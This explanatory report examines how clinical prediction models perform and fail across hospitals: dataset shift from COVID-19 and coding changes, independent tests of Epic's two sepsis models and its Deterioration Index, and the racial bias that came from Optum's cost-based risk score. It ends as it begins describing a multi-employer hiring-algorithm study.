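The pandemic reached all 24 hospitals, and a national change in medical coding does the same on a fixed date. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, cites research finding that when Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, and the reported death rate among these patients fell. This change would have affected a model that depends on sepsis codes at every US hospital at once. The supplement also cites an analysis of insurance claims from the switch between two editions of the international diagnosis codes, ICD-9 and ICD-10, in which the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed by more than 20%.

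Other shifts affect only one hospital. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, simulated the use of a mortality model on records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, changes in how many patients got blood tests for heart failure and for clots shifted the data. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, but this caused no detectable shift. In April 2020, by contrast, the data pooled across hospitals shifted as the first COVID-19 wave arrived.

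Local changes may well be the more common kind. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) studied four AI systems at one large healthcare organization and found that worse performance was associated more with changes in the availability and timing of data than with changes in the patients. Local changes can also accumulate over the years. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) describes a neural network that was trained on public records from a Boston hospital, using the inputs of Epic's sepsis model. The network's AUROC dropped from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. It was not Epic's own model, and some of that decade's changes were national, which data from a single hospital cannot separate from local ones.

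Local shifts do not produce correlated failure, however common they are. If one hospital buys a new laboratory machine and its model fails as a result, the model is no more likely to be failing elsewhere. Suppose each of 500 hospitals has a 4% chance every year that some local change breaks its model. About 20 fail in an ordinary year, and the correlation between any two hospitals is zero. Now add a shared shock that comes once a century on average and breaks the model at half of the hospitals. About 260 fail in a year with the shock. Across all years, the correlation rises to about 0.05, all of it due to the shock. Nearly nine in ten of a typical hospital's failures still fall in ordinary years, so a hospital that judged the risk from its own history would see mostly local failures.

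The two kinds of shift are not always distinct. A laboratory change becomes a shared shift if a manufacturer withdraws a test and hundreds of hospitals replace it in the same month. Some shocks are regional. Noori and colleagues also followed Epic's model for predicting missed appointments across the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, covering 2.9 million predictions between May and December 2025. During heat waves, floods and storms, missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points, and the model's AUROC, 0.646 over the whole period, fell by up to 0.084. A storm would presumably have the same effects at other New York health systems that use the model, but not at one in Arizona.

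The Veterans Health Administration uses one model to score more than five million patients on their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found no significant change in the model's performance between its 2016 and 2018 scores. By December 2020, positive predictive value among the highest-risk tenth of patients had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, adding about 18,000 false positives.

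Very little of this drop came from a loss of skill, since the model caught about 48% of cases in both years. But the outcome had become rarer, falling from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. Because the agency flags the top tenth of patients whatever the total risk, more of those flagged were bound to be false positives. The pandemic may not be the whole cause. The largest yearly drop came with the scores of December 2019, whose outcomes Kolla and colleagues measured in March 2020, when the first wave had barely begun.

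Neither the veterans' study nor the 24-hospital study had a comparison group that used a different model. Fever and a fast pulse also count toward the older SIRS checklist, so hospitals that relied on it would probably have had more alerts in April 2020 too. The 24-hospital study is good evidence that a shared shock can raise one model's alerts at many hospitals within the same few weeks. It doesn't show how much smaller the surge would have been if the hospitals had bought their models from different vendors.

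## The second Epic Sepsis Model: one design trained separately at each hospital system

Epic began developing version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan team published its test of version 1, and released it to customers in August 2022. Those dates come from an Epic statement in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Version 2 is a different kind of model and uses a different definition of sepsis. Epic recommends that customers train it on their own patients' data.

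The model is an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pulse is above 110, and gives each group a number. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors the earlier trees left, and adds up their numbers. In version 1, a fast pulse added the same amount to every patient's total. With trees, it can add more for a patient who also has a fever. Trees can also sort patients by whether a laboratory result is missing.

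The new training label is Sepsis-3, which Epic said did not exist when it developed version 1. Wong and colleagues applied this definition by counting patients as having sepsis if clinicians ordered a body fluid culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient's score on a standard organ failure scale rose by two or more points at around the same time. The label no longer depends on billing codes, but a patient whose infection nobody suspects still counts as a non-case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their own test has the same gap, because it could not include untreated sepsis.

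### What each health system can change

Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts system with nine hospitals, trained its own copy of the model. Epic set the architecture, inputs and hyperparameters (settings such as the number and depth of the trees), according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Mass General Brigham matched each input to the equivalent item in its records and fitted the model to about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023, using Epic's training target, Sepsis-3.

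Training on local data gives customers more control than they had with version 1. In Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), two of the company's clinicians wrote that predictive models "require analysis and tuning" in each setting, but tuning version 1 meant little more than choosing a threshold. The news site STAT obtained Epic's documents for version 2, and its article *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* described the advice to train on local data as a major shift.

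Customers do not have to follow this advice. Epic also supplies a "global" copy that is already trained, which Tuttle and colleagues tested at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system near Boston. Any customers that run the global copy share the same model, as version 1 customers do.

### The test at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits that did not lead to admission. Each of the four health systems had trained its own copy. To compare the copies, the researchers found the cutoff score at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases and measured the false alarms at that cutoff.

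| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
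| Median warning before sepsis began (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2. One of the four sites was just below that range and two were above it, so this time independent testing supported the vendor's claim.

Version 2 also clearly outperformed version 1 on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity was 7% to 14%. Staff following version 1 would therefore have evaluated 7 to 14 patients for each sepsis case, compared with 4 to 8 for version 2.

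Late alerts, which undermined version 1, also seem to be less of a problem in version 2. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2's AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03.

The test could have overstated version 2's accuracy because clinicians saw its alerts. An alert might have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, and so helped create the case it was credited with predicting. Wong and colleagues argue that this effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the sites had already been using version 1 alerts. Mass General Brigham and Tufts tested version 2 without showing clinicians its alerts and found AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86, which supports this argument.

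The sites with the lowest AUROCs, Michigan and Oregon, were large referral centers where more of the sepsis began after patients had left the emergency department. This fits the earlier finding that sepsis is harder to predict in very sick patients. Mass General Brigham found the same pattern within one system, where the AUROC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

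### Why a copied threshold can fail

A threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory. Michigan would have missed more cases, possibly many more, if it had used Emory's threshold, while Emory would have caught more cases but raised more false alarms with Michigan's.

One reason is that a version 2 score is not a probability. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Because the model is trained separately at each system, the same record could also score 20 at one system and 35 at another, whereas version 1 would give it the same score at both. Patients also differ between systems, and the four-system test can't separate the effect of those differences from the effect of separate training.

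Epic suggests 25 as a starting threshold for evaluating the model. At Tufts, that threshold caught 62% of sepsis cases with a positive predictive value of 14.5%. It would have caught fewer than 60% at Michigan and more at the other three sites. A default that many customers adopt unchanged is another component they share, and it could cause missed cases at some hospitals and too many alerts at others.

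Upgrading brings a similar risk if hospitals keep their old alert threshold. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 gave the best balance between missed cases and false alarms, flagging 21% of all encounters and catching 82% of the sepsis cases. If the hospitals had kept a typical version 1 threshold of 6, they would have flagged even more encounters. The best threshold also varied among patients, and was 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

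### The blind spot in the first hour

Version 2 depends heavily on the complete blood count, a routine test of blood cells. Epic found that scores in the first hour of a visit varied too much when this result was missing, and it recommends disregarding those scores. Wong and colleagues followed that advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count by then, because these patients had no usable score before their sepsis began.

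The exclusion removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, 20.0% at MetroHealth, 15.4% in Oregon and 9.8% at Emory. The headline sensitivity of 60% applies only to the cases that remained. If the excluded cases count as missed, sensitivity falls to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory, with the other two sites in between.

That may overstate the harm. These patients met a definition that requires a culture and antibiotics, so clinicians presumably recognized many of them without the model's help. But a hospital would be wrong to expect the model to cover every patient who arrives. The gap also exists at every site that follows Epic's advice, whether or not the site trains its own copy, and the size of the gap depends on how quickly the local laboratory returns a blood count. A hospital could shrink the gap by speeding up the test, but retraining alone would not supply a missing result.

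### Counting patients or counting predictions

The AUROCs reported so far for version 2, except the three by hospital unit, treat each hospital visit as one case. The model succeeds if the patient's score passes the threshold at any time before sepsis begins. But the software produces a score every 15 minutes, and staff have to decide how to respond to each alert when it appears.

Suppose a patient's score stays above the threshold for the 24 hours before sepsis begins. Evaluating the model per patient counts this as one correct prediction. Evaluating each score separately, by whether sepsis began within the next four hours, counts it as 96 predictions, of which 16 are correct and 80 are false alarms.

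Wong and colleagues tested version 2 over two time horizons. With a four-hour horizon, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86, and its positive predictive value was between 2% and 4%. There were 69 high scores for each correct one at Michigan and 24 at Emory. When sepsis could begin at any time in the rest of the stay, those ratios fell to 8 at Michigan and 7 at Emory. So the model is better for choosing which patients to put on a watchlist than for alerting a nurse that sepsis is about to begin.

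The drop was larger at Tufts, where Tuttle and colleagues studied 31,951 hospitalizations from the late summer and fall of 2024.

| Method at Tufts (threshold of 25) | AUROC | Positive predictive value | False alarms per correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| By patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| By prediction, sepsis within eight hours | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first row is biased as well as answering a different question. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it discards any earlier false alarms. For the others it uses the highest score of the entire stay. Their stays lasted a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, which left little time for a false alarm. (The difference in time worked the other way in Kamran and colleagues' study of version 1.)

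The gap between 0.62 at Tufts and the higher prediction-level results elsewhere is harder to interpret. At Mass General Brigham, which also used an eight-hour horizon, the AUROC was 0.84. Tuttle and colleagues attribute the better result there to local training. That may explain part of the gap, but they also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, while the other studies seem to have pooled predictions from all hours. Both high scores and sepsis are most common soon after arrival, so scoring new arrivals higher than patients on their third day raises a pooled AUROC but not an hourly one.

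The Tufts team also simulated muting, in which an alert silences further alerts on the same patient for eight hours. The AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Their explanation is that patients who develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, and muting then hides the later alert that would have been useful. This is a problem because Wong and colleagues recommend the same kind of silencing, which substantially reduced alerts at their four sites. A hospital that follows their advice should test the alerts with muting applied, because the raw score can perform well even if the alerts that remain do not.

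### Three definitions of sepsis at Mass General Brigham

The Mass General Brigham test covered 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024. The researchers scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reporting of hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
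| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Epic designed the model for Sepsis-3, but it ranked patients best under the SEP-1 definition. SEP-1 cases were less than half as common, so a larger share of alerts were false by that definition. A hospital could reasonably call version 2 excellent or mediocre depending on which definition its quality department uses.

The choice of patients matters at least as much. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Many were probably easy to distinguish from patients with a serious infection. Among people admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Age made a similar difference at Tufts, where the AUROC was 0.86 for patients aged 34 to 69 and 0.75 for older patients, who accounted for just over half of the sepsis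 cases.

The Mass General Brigham team also repeated the timing test that had revealed version 1's weakness. Counting only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order did not change the AUROC for Sepsis-3. This offers limited reassurance, because the team dated the start of Sepsis-3 from the culture or antibiotics, so the cutoff removed almost nothing that the main analysis had included.

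Lactate is a better check, and when the team counted only scores before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75. A change in the patients counted is a more likely explanation than the model still relying on signs of clinicians' suspicion. The cutoff probably left a smaller group of patients in whom sepsis was more common and who resembled one another more closely. A summary measure of positive predictive value across all thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which would not normally happen if the model had simply lost useful information. Wong and colleagues, who moved the cutoff only for patients with sepsis, saw the AUROC fall by no more than 0.02 when they used the lactate order.

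Version 2 therefore probably leaks less than version 1, whose AUROC dropped to 0.47 in the strictest test. But 0.75 may be a realistic AUROC for the patients clinicians are unsure about.

### Version 1 is still running

In May 2025, Epic reported that 125 organizations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. By August, 95 were using version 2, but more than 100 still used version 1, three years after Epic released the replacement. Wong and colleagues found that version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site, on every measure and at every threshold.

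Even the University of Michigan used version 1 for live alerts until it switched to version 2 in late 2024. Its researchers had documented version 1's weaknesses in 2021, so lack of information can't explain why the university kept using it.

The work involved in switching is a plausible reason for staying with version 1. A hospital that does nothing keeps version 1. To move to version 2 properly, it has to match the inputs, gather past data, train a copy, test it and choose a new threshold. An Epic spokesperson said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* that the company was working with customers to adopt the new version, and that those already using it had seen more timely alerts and fewer false positives. But releasing a better model did not withdraw the old one, and the organizations that stayed with version 1 still share its flaws.

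### How much local training helps

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson said the company had designed the current model's localization features to address differences between hospitals, and cited the four-system test.

That test can't show what local training contributed, because Epic changed the type of model, the label and the training procedure together, and all four sites trained their own copies. None of these studies compared copies with and without local training on the same patients. The copy at Tufts, which had no local training, had an AUROC of 0.86. That is mid-range for the locally trained copies, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the new design. But the comparison is loose because Tufts used a different window before sepsis and a simpler organ-failure score.

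Version 2 roughly halved the errors, but the relative differences between sites remained. With version 1, the share of case and non-case pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order ranged from 16% at the best of the four sites to 35% at the worst. With version 2, it ranged from 8% to 18%. The worst site's error rate was a little over twice the best site's with both versions.

A "local" copy also usually serves a whole hospital system rather than a single hospital. Mass General Brigham's copy served two academic centers, five community hospitals and two small rural ones. It worked about equally well in all three groups, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90. Performance may vary more between hospitals in other networks. Patel and colleagues obtained separate version 1 results for the nine hospitals in an earlier study of one network, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

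If every hospital system trained a single copy, the 731 hospitals on version 2 would be running 95 different models. The formula for correlated failures gives an idea of the possible benefit. Suppose each hospital has a 5% chance of failure in a year, hospitals that share a copy always fail together, and all hospital systems are the same size. The expected number of failures is then about 37 a year in every row below.

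| What the hospitals share | Standard deviation of yearly failures |
|---|---|
| One identical model | 159 |
| One copy per system, with a correlation of 0.2 between copies | 73 |
| One copy per system, with copies failing independently | 16 |
| Nothing | 6 |

Most of the possible benefit depends on how independent the copies are, and no study has measured that. They would be close to independent for failures that start with local conditions, but much less so for faults in what Epic supplies to every copy, such as the Sepsis-3 label or the handling of the first hour.

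A new disease would also affect all the copies, since none of them would have been trained on it. Mass General Brigham detected no decline in performance over its six-month test, but no shock on the scale of COVID-19 occurred in that time. Local training would let a health system refit its copy afterwards without waiting for Epic, but a small hospital could take a long time to collect enough data. The two rural hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study each saw about 1,000 patients a month. Either one alone would need almost three years to collect the 35,000 visits that Epic recommends for training, and those visits would include only about 320 cases of sepsis.

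## Two other hospital scores: the Epic Deterioration Index and a cost-based risk score

The Epic Deterioration Index estimates the risk that a hospital patient will soon get much worse, whatever the cause. The Hospitalist describes it as an ordinal logistic regression, a type of model related to version 1 of the sepsis model. It handles four ranked outcomes: a call to the rapid response team (critical care staff who come to the bedside), transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest and death. The index uses vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, and updates every 15 minutes.

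At least 100 US hospital systems use the Epic Deterioration Index, according to *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) call it the most widely available AI score of its kind and note that Epic gives hospitals incentives to use its algorithms. Epic had not published a study of how it developed the index. The Food and Drug Administration had cleared two competing scores but not Epic's.

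### Use in COVID-19 patients

In the spring of 2020, some hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index to judge which COVID-19 patients were likely to need intensive care. Epic had built the index before the disease existed, and no outside group had yet published a test of it on these patients.

Karandeep Singh's group at Michigan published one of the first such tests in 2021 and found an AUROC of 0.79. At a threshold of 69, the index flagged 39% of the patients who deteriorated, and 74% of the patients it flagged deteriorated. Patel and colleagues, who collected these figures, rate the test as having a high risk of selection bias because it covered only COVID-19 patients. That is a good reason for caution when including the result in an average for all inpatients, but COVID-19 patients were the ones the hospitals were worried about.

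The index may have worked on a new disease because it predicts deterioration. A patient whose oxygen level was falling was likely to need intensive care, whichever infection was responsible. Hospitals that relied on the index in early 2020 therefore seem to have made a reasonable choice, though they could not have known that at the time. If the index had failed on COVID-19 patients, it would probably have failed at all of those hospitals together.

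Independent tests have also supported Epic's accuracy figures for the Deterioration Index, unlike its figures for version 1 of the sepsis model. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 across 542,983 encounters, compared with 0.80 at three sites for which Epic reported results.

### The comparison with free scores at Yale

An AUROC of 0.79 doesn't show whether a hospital needs the product, because simpler tools might do as well. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) adds up points for abnormal vital signs, is free, and needs no computer. Edelson and colleagues compared NEWS with Epic's index and four other scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between 2019 and 2023. They counted a patient as deteriorating if the patient died on the ward or moved from there to intensive care within 24 hours of a score, which happened in 4.6% of stays.

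To make the comparison fair, the researchers matched each score's thresholds to NEWS. At the lower threshold, each score had roughly the same sensitivity as a NEWS of 5. At the higher threshold, each had about the same rate of false alarms among non-cases as a NEWS of 7.

| Score | AUROC | Positive predictive value, lower threshold | Deteriorating patients flagged, higher threshold | Median warning, higher threshold (hours) |
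|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART (proprietary) | 0.90 | 17.3% | 76% | 11 |
| NEWS2 (free) | 0.83 | 8.7% | 65% | 6 |
| NEWS (free) | 0.83 | 9.5% | 67% | 8 |
| Rothman Index (proprietary) | 0.83 | 6.9% | 47% | 0 |
| Epic Deterioration Index (proprietary) | 0.81 | 6.3% | 54% | 1 |
| MEWS (free) | 0.76 | 8.2% | 65% | 5 |

The positive predictive values count each score reading separately. Epic's index looks better when the results are counted by hospital stay, but at the lower threshold the free NEWS score still did slightly better. NEWS flagged 115,301 stays and caught 14,055 deteriorations, while Epic's index flagged 121,471 stays and caught 13,685.

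The median warning of one hour reflects missed cases as much as late alerts, because Edelson and colleagues counted every missed deterioration as zero hours of warning. At the higher threshold, Epic's index missed 46% of deteriorations.

Two of the authors hold a patent on eCART and receive royalties, and one of them owns part of AgileMD, the company that sells it. This is a reason for caution about eCART's first place, though it matters less for the comparison between Epic's index and NEWS. The study's design may also have put Epic's index at a disadvantage, because staff could see its scores during the study. If they responded to a high score and prevented a transfer, that score counted as a false alarm. Results were similar at campuses with and without alerts to nurses' phones, which suggests that this effect was small.

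In earlier studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt, Epic's index appeared to perform better than NEWS. But the Vanderbilt study counted rapid response calls as deterioration, and staff may have made some of those calls because the index was high. It is still unclear which score is better, so a hospital can't assume that the proprietary one is.

The index's AUROC also varied within the Yale system, from 0.86 at one campus to 0.73 at another, where patients were the oldest and died most often. NEWS fell from 0.87 to 0.78 between the same two campuses, so much of the index's decline probably came from patients who are harder for any score to rank. A University of Minnesota study, *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023), examined more than five million of the index's predictions for 13,737 patients. Discrimination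 was acceptable when measured per prediction but poor when measured per stay, and the index performed worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. A hospital that treats only a few such patients a year would struggle to detect that difference in its own records.

### Lower mortality at 11 New Jersey hospitals

The most favorable evidence for the index comes from RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system that set up a committee in February 2023 to test it at its flagship hospital. The committee found the alerts oversensitive and adjusted them, settling on a "red" band for scores of 60 or higher, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. Red alerts went to the rapid response team rather than to the patient's own doctor or nurse. They arrived as notifications on the team's mobile devices, according to Pennic (2026),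 *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*. RWJBarnabas then extended the arrangement to ten more hospitals.

The evaluation, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, compared outcomes before and after the change for 23,132 high-risk patients. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reported that mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

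The headline figure of 18% is a reduction in the odds of death, not the death rate, after adjustment for patients' risk. The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, which suggests that some of the improvement came from differences between the earlier and later patients. Starting from a death rate of 23.1%, an 18% cut in the odds gives a rate of about 19.8%, or roughly three fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. That would still be a very large benefit.

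Other changes in the same period may have reduced deaths. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* mentions a new sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths. The health system was also still moving hospitals onto Epic's record software, a project due to finish in October 2024.

The extra calls probably don't explain the whole benefit. Rapid response teams saw about 12 more of every 100 high-risk patients than before. It seems unlikely that those visits alone prevented three deaths, because they would have had to save about one in four of the additional patients without significantly more transfers to intensive care. Some of the benefit may have come from earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway, and some from the other changes.

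The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness and the alerts. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said in Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm." The results cover only patients whom the index rated as high risk. In one outside test that Patel and colleagues list, a threshold of 60 caught just 30% of deteriorations.

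A study at one academic hospital, Stanford, was better designed to isolate the effect of an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above an alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be almost equally sick, but only one triggers the alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert and the response to it. Among 9,938 patients, the alerts were associated with a 10.4 percentage point lower risk of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's summary of the study.

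The estimate applies mainly to patients near the threshold of 65, on four general medicine units. It is also hard to combine with the New Jersey result, because a rapid response call counted as a bad outcome at Stanford but was the treatment in New Jersey. At Stanford, an alert prompted the patient's nurses and doctors to confer.

A randomized trial could provide stronger evidence about Epic's index. NEJM Journal Watch describes such a trial of a different warning system, which analyzes nurses' documentation. The trial covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units in two health systems. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units randomly assigned to the system and 0.95% in the others. Because both groups of units ran at the same time, a new sepsis policy or a milder winter would have affected both.

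### How a mediocre ranking can still help

The Yale figures show how a score with middling discrimination could be useful. At its higher threshold of 54, Epic's index flagged 10.5% of stays. About 24% of the flagged patients deteriorated, compared with 2.4% of the rest. A response team that can visit one patient in ten would therefore reach more than half of the deteriorating patients by following the index, but only about a tenth by choosing at random.

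Whether that is good enough depends on what the alert leads to. A positive predictive value of 24% means about three unnecessary visits for each patient who will deteriorate. The visits are worthwhile if the average benefit of seeing a deteriorating patient is more than about three times the downside of an unnecessary visit. That is plausible if an unnecessary visit takes only some of a nurse's time. It is less plausible if every alert leads to a drug with serious side effects, or if staff are so short of time that each false alarm keeps them from a sicker patient.

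This argument applies equally to the free scores. A NEWS of 7 would have flagged 14% of the Yale stays and 67% of the deteriorations. Like the MetroHealth sepsis trial, the New Jersey study did not test the response without the model, for example by having NEWS trigger the same calls. Even if the alerts caused the whole fall in deaths, the study supports giving a response team a reasonable trigger and the authority to act on it, but does not show that the trigger has to be Epic's.

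### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Impact Pro, a commercial risk score, had a different problem. It predicted its target well, but the target was wrong. Health systems used the score to choose patients for care management programs, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reports an estimate that the score affected 100 million Americans. *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care* (2024) names the developer as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

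*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, revealed the flaw. The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. Spending was a convenient stand-in for need because sick people usually cost more and insurers record every payment.

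But spending also depends on whether people get the care they need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They suggested possible reasons, including transportation, the demands of work and child care, discrimination by doctors and lower trust in the health system.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other, who has more trouble getting appointments, will cost $8,200. If a program admits everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, it will admit only the first patient, even if the score predicts cost perfectly. The same thing happens at every health system that uses the score and has a similar gap in access to care, and the amount of harm depends on the size of that gap.

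### Why accuracy tests missed it

Standard checks compare a model's predictions with the outcome it was built to predict. By that measure, the score worked about equally well for both groups.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the program's cutoff score | 4.8 | 3.8 |

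The costs match closely, so the score was well calibrated for cost in each group. The difference appears only in the illnesses. Let *R* be the score, *C* the cost and *H* the patient's health needs. The usual test compares the average *C* of Black and White patients with the same *R*, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues compared their average *H*.

Hospitals had little reason to make the second comparison. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, and it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that carefully checked the score against its own claims would have repeated the developer's choice of cost as the measure, much as a hospital that checks the first sepsis model against billing codes repeats Epic's choice of those codes.

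Obermeyer and colleagues could look further because they had one large academic hospital's health records as well as its scores and claims. They compared diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results at each score level for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

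The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its program, and 17.7% of them were Black. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

The hospital asked doctors to consider patients with scores in the top 45%, but the doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each score level, at the same rates as the doctors, would have made that share 18.3%. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level would have made it 26.9%.

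The researchers also trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, with the same method but different targets.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospitalizations | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

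The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last, even though each model predicted all the outcomes reasonably well. A buyer comparing the models on accuracy might therefore have missed how much the choice of target mattered. Training the total-cost model on one hospital's own patients did not remove the bias, because the local data contained the same gap between illness and spending.

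### What one discovery could correct

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found that the flaw extended beyond the original hospital. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients.

The developer and the researchers then replaced the model's target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 illnesses. They began an unpaid collaboration to develop a better version for a future release.

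This case fits Hedden and Raghavan's suggestion that a shared algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect. Data from one hospital were enough to expose a flaw that had reached every health system using the score, and the developer could in principle correct it for all of them with one update.

The correction also has to reach users, and there is little public information on whether it has. The 2019 paper describes releasing a better version as a goal. Later that year, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth about the score, according to a news report listed in the AI Incident Database. In his February 2024 testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer said that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today." He was referring to a family of algorithms from public and private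 developers, and did not say whether Optum had released the corrected score or how many customers had adopted it.

Changing vendors might not have helped either. Nonprofit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar models of their own. These models could fail the same patients without sharing any code, because they also predicted cost. A correction by Optum would fix only Optum's product, and each of the other developers would have to correct its own.

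In a 2019 *Nature* article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Obermeyer said that rerunning a model with a new target is easy but deciding what the target should be is hard. Chronic illnesses are also an imperfect measure of need, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. A buyer can at least find out what a score predicts. In the 2024 testimony, Obermeyer said that many developers still described their cost predictors as measuring "health risks" or "health needs". He proposed that public insurance programs evaluate such products on independent data before paying for them.

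## One hiring vendor's models at 156 employers

The hospital studies compare institutions that treat different people. They can show that a sepsis model misses many cases in both Houston and Michigan, but not whether a second hospital would miss the same patient as the first. Job applicants, however, apply to more than one employer, and a vendor that screens them for many employers has a record of each application.

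*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from pymetrics, a company whose models screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Each applicant has an anonymous ID that links their applications across employers.

### How pymetrics screened applicants

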